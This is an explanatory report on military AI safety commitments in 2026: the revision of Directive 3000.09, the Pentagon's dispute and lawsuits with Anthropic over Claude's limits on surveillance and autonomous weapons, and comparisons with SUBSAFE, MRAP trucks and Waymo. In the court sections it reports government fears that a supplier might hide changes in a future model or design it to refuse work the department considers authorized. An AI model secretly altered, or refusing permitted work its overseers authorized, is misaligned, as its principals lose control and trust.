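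Trump did not specify which parts to change. He wanted the update to keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the 2020 promise of "governable" AI. Commanders remain accountable for the use of AI. The memorandum does not provide for auditing a system's data or methods, and the only bias it mentions is ideological. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismissed the memorandum's assurances on constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

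Trump also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Programs might use these methods to comply with the new weapons rule, which was due a month earlier. The annual review could correct any mismatch between the two, but only after programs had worked under the first version of the rule for a year.

The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security argued for tighter definitions and against an overhaul. Searches of public sources in early December 2026 found no new version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The 2023 directive remains the latest public version. Meanwhile, planning for the Autonomous Warfare Command has continued. Vincent reported that officials had approved its mission, which includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned systems.

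Updating the directive quickly need not weaken it. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon explicitly include software that chooses targets and commands other weapons. People still tend to apply the definition to the drone or missile that delivers the attack. If the department adopted the proposal, more systems would have to meet the directive's requirements.

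Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, feared that the revised policy would be weaker. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths under a rule it had 90 days to write. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, had anyone assigned to work on civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he wanted answers by June 26. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that his team had written the existing policy to accommodate new technology.

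A Pentagon official also told NOTUS that the department maintained in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop." That is a stronger commitment than the directive makes, since it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban weapons that attack without further action by an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discussed the 2012 version, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in department policy. Anyone who relied on the official's statement could conclude that a weapon broke the department's promise even if it fully complied with the directive.

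### What Congress did

A section of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 already required the secretary to notify Congress of waivers under the directive within 30 days. According to AGORA, the same section amended a provision of the previous year's act to cover legal reviews in the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may allow the department to waive parts of the directive without notifying Congress. The directive's own waiver covers only the senior review, but the board can waive any non-statutory requirement, which on its face includes the directive's rules on testing. If the board waived one of those rules, the department could argue that it did not have to notify Congress because it had used the board's authority, not the directive's. There is no public evidence that the board has done this. Lawmakers could prevent it by extending the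 notification duty to any waiver of the directive, whatever authority is used.

Putting the rules into law would be a stronger remedy, because the board cannot waive a statute. On June 10, 2026, five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write part of the directive's testing protocol for fully autonomous weapons into law. The bill would also require the department to report incidents involving such weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. It would bar the military from using AI to decide on the use of a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment."

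The bill repeats the directive's vaguest phrase without explaining it, so a court or an auditor would have as much trouble applying it as outsiders do now. Liang reported that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the language came from two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor, so the full Senate or negotiations with the House could still remove the committee's proposed provisions. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that new technology could make a policy in this field outdated within six months. That counts against writing detailed test methods into law, but it is a weaker objection to requiring tests or accident reports, since those requirements need not change with the technology.

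### The argument for speed

Hegseth and others who want faster fielding argue that rivals are moving faster, that delay leads to deaths, and that people learn more from using a system than from testing it. Each claim is partly true, but none is enough to justify relaxing safety rules.

The best evidence about rivals comes from Ukraine. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides there, and that Russia has come closest to a drone that can find and attack targets entirely by itself. Its researchers argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But they are inconsistent about how far Russia has got, writing first that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In his own memo, Hegseth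 credits the United States with a lead in military AI.

Even if Russia is ahead, safety rules may not be the reason. CSIS blames grand plans imposed from the top, separate programs in each service and too much effort spent on connecting old systems. It does not blame testing or Directive 3000.09. No weapon had gone through the directive's complete senior review in its first ten years, so the review can hardly have delayed one. The review requirement could have discouraged engineers from proposing such weapons, but that would be hard to measure, and explaining the rules more clearly might solve the problem as well as weakening them would.

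People die when delays leave troops without a defense against an attack. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Robots can also take over dangerous missions, so that there is no crew to rescue if an aircraft is shot down. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

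But the existing directive already exempts some defensive systems and allows a waiver for urgent military need, so urgent defense does not require a looser rule for every other weapon. A weapon that fails can also kill the people it was meant to protect, and those deaths have to be weighed against the lives lost to delay. Gallego added that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or civilians, so that the host country would expel American forces. He gave no example, but the possibility is a reason to test weapons against deception as well as in ordinary use.

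Some mathematics supports the claim about learning. Suppose a system completes 30 independent test events without failing. If its true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. They cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 100. To be equally confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they would need about 3,000 uses without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent. Few test programs can run 3,000 events, but troops might use a system that many times in weeks.

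Users also notice things that testers miss. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, and its developers added functions as frontline units needed them. Hegseth wanted the same kind of feedback "within days not years."

The calculation assumes that somebody records every failure and that the 3,000 uses include the dangerous conditions. NASA flew for years with damaged O-rings, and its managers concluded that the damage was tolerable. Engineers learned little about real attacks from fielding missile interceptors early, because no enemy fired at them, and early fielding left fewer interceptors for tests. Testers can seek out a rare danger, as the V-22's test pilots did after the Marana crash. Delta is also a favorable example, because a person usually has time to notice an error on a map before anyone fires.

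CSIS researchers want the military to experiment with autonomy now in its own exercises, in places it controls, and to analyze performance and risk after each mission. This form of realistic testing supports giving troops prototypes earlier, but not letting them use a weapon in combat before anyone knows how it fails.

### When an open revision is erosion

A published revision is an open decision to change a commitment, so it is not erosion, even if it makes weapons more dangerous. Critics can see the change and blame the official who signed it.

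Neither of the 2026 documents has gone that far. Trump ordered a change to the directive but left the 2023 text in force until the department replaces it. A program that skipped realistic testing in August 2026 because its managers expected a looser rule would have eroded the existing one. Hegseth openly changed the department's priorities in January but did not withdraw the 2020 principles. A manager who fields an untested system and cites the memo's slogan "speed wins" still breaks the promise of reliability, unless the Barrier Removal Board has recorded a waiver.

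The hardest case to classify is a new directive that the department has signed but not published. Officials would be following a valid rule, so inside the department nothing would have eroded. But allies, soldiers' families and most of Congress would still be relying on the 2023 text. For them, practice would have departed from a standing commitment through a decision they could not see, which meets the definition of erosion. If Hegseth instead missed the September deadline for rewriting the 2023 rules, those rules still apply in full.

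## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon's contract deadline

Hegseth's January 2026 memo gave the Defense Department 180 days, until July 8, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. A company that accepts this term can no longer prohibit any lawful military use of its model. Because of its safety commitment, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to accept the term for two uses. Hegseth then gave the company a separate, much earlier deadline.

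Both sides gave their emails and memos to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so the sequence of events is unusually well documented. Judge Rita Lin set it out in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes most of the facts in it.

### The two uses

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which Anthropic has also publicly called fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed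 an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept these two. The department had therefore made this demand of Anthropic before Hegseth's memo extended it to every supplier.

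Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. On autonomous warfare, he told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as models improve. In a public statement reproduced in Daily Nous' *Anthropic’s Statement on the Department of War’s Demands*, the company said it had offered to work with the department to make autonomous warfare systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

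Anthropic objected to surveillance partly on technical grounds, because it thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", a problem that no improvement in reliability would fix.

Some outside evidence suggests that autonomous targeting is still difficult. Katrina Manson, the historian of Project Maven, said in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the Pentagon's drones. Software trained to identify Chinese destroyers recognized them only sometimes. But she was describing image-recognition software, so her account supports caution about autonomous weapons in general more than it supports Anthropic's claim about Claude.

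The limit on weapons is also unclear in some cases. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of enemy tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected or choosing targets themselves. A supplier and a commander could disagree in good faith about whether a ban on autonomous warfare covers that attack.

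### The February ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

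The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to it. The deadline was more than four months earlier than the January memo required, and Lin's account gives no operational reason for it. She later found that the government had not shown any urgency that would justify punishing the company without a hearing.

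Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As written, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude even for payroll.

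The paperwork followed Hegseth's announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page justification dated March 2, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from all department systems within 180 days.

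### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. Each allows officials to exclude a supplier that could compromise government systems. Congress passed the older law in 2010 out of concern that an adversary might sabotage military technology. The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
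|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 law | 2018 law |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the government's measures | April 8: the judges refuse to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins most of its claims | September 25: the department wins, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Lin refuses to delay her injunction | October 13: Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

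Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it.

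The government then changed its argument and said that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. This worry has some force because Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new models leaves testers little time to look for hidden changes. That is true for every AI supplier, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

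The changed argument also raises doubts about the ultimatum. Government lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. If that was the real fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing. Lin took the lawyers' statement as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have saved the company.

The appeals court gave the department much more latitude. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI while American forces were fighting Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered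 authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Searches in early December 2026 found no decision on the petition.

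For now, the department can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's judgment covers the wider measures, including the order to civilian agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. She did not require the department to buy Claude, and in her view the department had always been free to choose another supplier.

### Who should decide what the military may do

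Hegseth argued mainly on democratic grounds, writing that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier wrote its own limits, commanders would also have to remember which model they could use for which mission.

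Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would be absurd during a missile attack. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had been offering an exception to its own ban, and she found no evidence that it wanted any other part in operational decisions. Still, an officer could reasonably think that a required phone call gave Anthropic a veto.

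Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The government's record contains no explanation of the executive's concern, and Amodei told the department before the deadline that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions." Anthropic claimed only that it knew how its models failed and would not sell them for work they could not do safely. An aircraft maker can likewise warn pilots against descending too fast without taking over military decisions. The comparison suits the limit on weapons better than the one on surveillance, which depends on a judgment about what the government should be allowed to do to its citizens. Hegseth did not want companies to make that kind of judgment, but the government has an obvious interest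 in loosening the limits on itself.

A contract term that allows "any lawful use" restricts autonomous weapons less than it seems to, because the Defense Department can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on those weapons, without a vote in Congress. A supplier that accepts the term in reliance on the current policy may find that the department has relaxed the policy a few months later.

Congress could settle much of this. The defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. Liang reports that the bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than bills from several Democratic senators, and that the House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Legal limits would meet Hegseth's objection because elected officials would have set them, and the limits would apply to every supplier's model.

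### What other laboratories accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, the company's main rival, OpenAI, announced a deal to supply the department. Amodei attacked the deal in a memo to employees that the news site *The Information* later published. According to the published version, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the department had told the public about it was false.

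Amodei was describing a competitor on the day his own company lost its government business, so his memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. The memo does raise a real difference between contractual and technical limits. A contract can forbid a use without preventing it, and Anthropic was in that situation because it could not see what the department asked Claude to do. A technical safeguard can make the model refuse a task even when the contract permits it. Whether such a safeguard replaces the two bans depends on which tasks it blocks and who can switch it off.

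Other laboratories had openly loosened their policies on military work before Hegseth set his 2026 deadlines, so the deadlines cannot have caused those changes. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies but kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting their rival Anthropic in the appeals court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did former service secretaries and 149 former judges.

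### Why the limits held

The form of the demand probably helped, because Hegseth wanted new contract language and Anthropic could not accept "all lawful uses" while still forbidding two of them. In most of the earlier cases, managers could let a commitment lapse without telling anyone. Amodei had to either sign the new language or use his authority to refuse it, and outsiders would eventually learn which he did.

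Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations. It kept these two, and told the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, neither had held up the military's use of Claude.

The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic had enough other business to afford losing it. This explains why Hegseth also threatened the company's commercial revenue with his ban on contractors. Anthropic expected the full set of government measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

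The effect of publicity is harder to judge. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had discussed them with *The New York Times* on February 12. After that, backing down would have been embarrassing. Yet Lin concluded that the publicity provoked the punishment. The private talks had stayed respectful, and she thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had made an example of the company. A less public refusal might have done Anthropic less harm, although it would also have been easier to abandon.

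Court action helps explain how Anthropic could maintain its position after refusing on February 26, though not the refusal itself, since the company had not yet sued. Lin's injunction came less than four weeks after the ultimatum expired and suspended the broadest measures before many customers had left.

### The cost to Anthropic

By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several trade associations told the court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and feared that the government might treat them the same way.

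The government replied that Anthropic still spoke freely and that its valuation had risen. Lin answered that her injunction had been protecting the company. Her ruling does not protect Anthropic's defense business from the designation that the appeals court upheld. The company had estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other department-related work. If the September decision stands, part of that loss may be permanent.

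The government has also lost something, because it was removing a model the defense secretary admired. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the company was offering for cyber defense. News reports at the time said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it.

### Did military use change?

At first it changed very little. In the interview published on March 27, a month after the ultimatum, Manson said American forces were using Claude alongside Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, in the war with Iran. She said Claude was speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in video. US Central Command had struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 7,800 by the time she spoke.

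This was compatible with both Trump's phase-out period and Anthropic's limits, as long as people still chose the targets. Anthropic had refused to let Claude run a fully autonomous weapon, but its limits allowed Claude to help people attack thousands of targets faster.

The removal of Claude was under way by September. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*, Michael wrote early that month that the designation still applied. The appeals court's ruling let the removal continue. Neither source shows how much of the department was still using Claude by then.

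There is no public evidence that the military used Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, before or after the dispute. But Anthropic could not monitor how the department used its models, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. Just Security found no reports as of July 2026 that the United States had authorized any offensive fully autonomous weapon system, though the Pentagon is trying to build some. Manson described two projects, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed autonomous jet ski called Whiplash, and said early versions of both had been tried out in or near Ukraine.

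## Programs whose safety commitments held

Anthropic kept its two limits but is losing its defense business. Other organizations have kept safety commitments and still delivered what people were waiting for. Researchers know less about these cases because accident boards study accidents and auditors tend to pick troubled programs. Their findings therefore cannot show how often programs under similar pressure turned out well.

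Three programs whose safety commitments held help correct the bias from choosing programs that failed. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program certifies submarines against flooding, the Pentagon rushed mine-resistant trucks to Iraq in 2007, and Waymo has expanded a driverless taxi service in stages. Only Waymo's vehicles are autonomous. Choosing programs for their success also creates bias, and both the trucks and the taxis had safety failures. Still, the three programs allow a comparison of why commitments hold. The deadline may be weak, the technology may already be mature, or a safeguard may be strong enough to withstand deadline pressure.

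### How the Navy certifies its submarines

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians. The Navy started SUBSAFE two months later. According to Eccles (2013), in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*, the program's purpose is "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can control and recover from any flooding.

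SUBSAFE covers only the structures, systems and components that are critical to keeping water out of the submarine and to recovering from flooding. A sonar fault falls outside the program unless it affects one of these, even if it could ruin a patrol. The Navy records the program's boundary in reference books, so staff can look up whether a particular valve is inside it. The Pentagon's 2020 promise of reliable AI covers far more and has no such list.

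Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies the materials, the work and the tests against documented technical requirements. It does this near the end of about five years of construction and must maintain the certification for as long as the submarine serves. Shipyards must control any later work on a certified part, and since 1969 crews have also followed a schedule of maintenance checks.

In *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea describes two kinds of audit. A certification audit examines one submarine, and the Navy relies on it to clear the vessel for sea trials and unrestricted operations. A functional audit examines a shipyard or other facility, including its policies, procedures and actual practices. Functional audits could therefore catch practical drift before an accident reveals it.

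The Navy kept its existing submarines in service while it developed the safety program, but limited their depth and maneuvers until each had passed an independent recertification. It did not issue the program's requirements manual until 1974.

### Who can change a SUBSAFE requirement

A submarine program manager has a budget and a delivery date but cannot relax a SUBSAFE requirement without approval from both the organization that owns the technical requirements and the one that checks compliance. In 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan's office at the Naval Sea Systems Command owned those requirements, as he told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003).

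The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held SUBSAFE up as a model mainly because of this separation. NASA's shuttle managers had to weigh cost, schedule and safety against one another, and they also controlled the engineers and safety staff who were supposed to check them. The board also praised SUBSAFE's clear, achievable requirements, its relative immunity to budget pressure and its training, which used the loss of *Thresher* as a lesson. NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

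NASA and SUBSAFE differed sharply over waivers. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle items in its most critical categories, where a failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 percent. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. A manager has little reason to refuse another waiver when three-quarters of the items already have one. The board described SUBSAFE's waivers only as "minimal" and gave no count, so the size of the difference is unknown.

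Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the program's first 50 years. That claim excludes USS *Scorpion*, which the Navy lost in 1968 before certifying it. Orzalli had a stake in the program's reputation, but the loss of a submarine would be hard to hide.

The record is too long to attribute to luck. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s. If the risk had then halved without SUBSAFE, to an average of one loss per decade, the chance of 50 years without a loss would have been e⁻⁵, or less than 1 percent. However, this does not show that SUBSAFE caused the improvement, since ship design and crew training may also have improved.

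The board found a similar arrangement at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that independently verifies that Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The board wrote that the center faced no schedule or cost pressure. About 2.9 percent of launches failed under this system, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The board credited the verification with much of the improvement, but Air Force and commercial launches may have differed in other ways, such as the rockets they used.

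### The rush to buy mine-resistant trucks

By 2008 homemade bombs accounted for about 75 percent of US casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The flat underside of a Humvee, the Army's standard light truck, took the full force of a buried bomb. A mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP, sits higher and has a V-shaped hull that pushes the blast outward. In 2009 GAO described to Congress how the Pentagon bought MRAPs.

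| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders report an urgent need for 1,169 better-protected vehicles; the Marine Corps chooses armored Humvees |
| November 2006 | The Marine Corps orders its first 144 MRAPs |
| February 2007 | The first 10 MRAPs come off the production line, and the Navy approves production |
| March 2007 | Testing of competing designs begins |
| May 2007 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority |
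| October 2007 | The vehicles reach initial operational capability |
| June 2008 | Testing ends |
| July 2009 | Factories have built 16,204 vehicles, and troops have received 13,848 |

The longest delay came before testing began, when the commanders' request took 21 months to produce an order. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser, blamed officials who preferred more armor on Humvees and saw MRAPs as an obstacle to their long-range plans. In a January 2008 study quoted by the Honolulu Advertiser, Gayl estimated that mass purchases in 2005 could have prevented "hundreds of deaths and injuries". Gates similarly wrote in his memoir that he was surprised to learn that bureaucracy had blocked several earlier attempts to buy the vehicles, according to Defense News.

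### Why GAO called the purchase a success

The Navy's acquisition chief committed at the start to buying MRAPs as rapidly as possible without skipping any mandatory step, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). So managers overlapped the steps. They hired nine companies and ordered four vehicles from each for limited blast and driving tests. Two later rounds used stronger blasts and longer drives, up to 12,000 miles per vehicle, and troops tried the vehicles in simulated missions. The Pentagon test office approved the plan.

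In a large-scale case of concurrency, the Marine Corps ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. Pentagon policy normally called for full testing before fielding but let officials adapt the tests to an urgent need. The commitment therefore held both formally and in practice, though it protected troops less than full testing before fielding would have.

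The tests affected what the troops received. Officials used the results, along with cost and production rates, to decide which companies got larger orders. One company could not deliver its test vehicles in time, and another's did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. It also bought more than 100 vehicles from two companies but did not issue them to the troops because the first round of tests had revealed multiple problems.

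GAO thought the program succeeded mainly because it required only what existing technology could do. The Pentagon set few, flexible requirements and let each company offer its own design. The government also installed the radios and other electronics, after checking that the equipment did not interfere. Similar connections between different makers' products later caused trouble in the Navy's drone boats.

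According to GAO, the Pentagon ensured that companies used mature technology and stable designs "by setting a very short and inflexible schedule." Companies had only a few months to deliver, so they could not propose anything that still had to be invented. President Bush's 2004 deadline for missile interceptors had the opposite effect. The Pentagon had no finished interceptor to buy, so it fielded one that was still in development.

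GAO warned that other programs could not copy everything the MRAP program did. The top priority rating gave MRAP builders first access to scarce materials, and Congress provided about $22.7 billion, mostly outside the regular budget. A program with less money might not have been able to set aside 100 new trucks after they did badly in a test.

The schedule was also more flexible than GAO's phrase suggests. The Pentagon had aimed to have 3,500 MRAPs in Iraq by the end of 2007 but acknowledged in August that it would fall short, according to Defense News. By December, factories had built only 3,305, according to GAO's figures, and the government still had to fit each truck with radios and send it to Iraq. The program continued despite the shortfall because each truck was useful as soon as it arrived.

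### Protection from bombs and the danger of rollovers

Pentagon officials said in May 2008 that MRAPs had a casualty rate of 6 percent, compared with 22 percent for armored Humvees and 15 percent for the Abrams tank. Seven people had died in more than 150 attacks on MRAPs. *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Feickert 2008) reports these figures but not how officials calculated them. The tank's rate was higher than the MRAP's despite its much heavier armor, and insurgents may have attacked tanks with bigger bombs. Bomb size could also explain other differences between the rates. Even so, the gap between MRAPs and Humvees is large, and the MRAP's V-shaped hull offers a physical explanation for it.

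The shape that protected MRAP crews also made the trucks easier to tip over. Between November 2007 and June 2008, MRAPs had at least 66 accidents, nearly 40 of which involved a rollover, according to CBS News' *Normal Driving A Risk For Military Trucks*. Five soldiers drowned, two in April 2008 when a truck turning at 5 mph slid off a soft road shoulder into a canal, and three that June. By mid-2008, known deaths from rollovers were not far below deaths from attacks.

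Driving tests had found handling and safety problems in every company's vehicles, but GAO could not publish the details because they were classified, so it is unclear whether testers predicted the rollovers. By May 2008 companies had delivered 9,121 vehicles, so any design change might have meant altering thousands of them.

Brigadier General Michael Brogan, who ran the program, said the design gave up the low center of gravity that keeps a vehicle stable. More testing could not have removed the resulting danger of rollovers, but drivers might have learned of it sooner. A month after the April deaths, and more than a year after the first deliveries, the Army's safety center issued an alert that recommended practicing escapes from an overturned truck. DVIDS's *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents* describes the training that followed, which covered soft shoulders, canals,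 and limits on speed and terrain.

Fielding the trucks before engineers had solved the problem was probably right, because waiting would have left troops in Humvees. But the limits and the escape drills needed no new technology and could have come with the first trucks.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. It expanded much more slowly at first than it has since. Over its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that drivers would typically have reported to the police. Its service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*).

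By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. For crashes causing a serious injury or a death, it calculates a reduction of 95 percent.

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human figure on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall to 74 percent.

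The comparison has other limits. It sets Waymo against all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and it combines every version of the software. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public, so others can check the work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached the same general conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

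Expanding in stages lets a company gather evidence before it exposes more people to the risk. The rarer the harm, the more evidence it needs. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's count, so Waymo would probably have had none in its first million miles even if its cars drove no better than people. It would have needed about 14 million miles without such a crash to be 95 percent confident of doing better, since the chance of going that far without one at the human rate is about 5 percent (e^(−0.21 × 14.3)). Each new kind of road requires new evidence, and the 82 percent figure excludes freeways.

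Waymo also commits to assessing every new version of its software against set criteria before release, to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The crash figures are good evidence that its cars are safe on city streets, but they cannot show whether staff completed that assessment before each release.

### The freeway restriction

Waymo had opened freeways to its cars in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the construction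 incident involved no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

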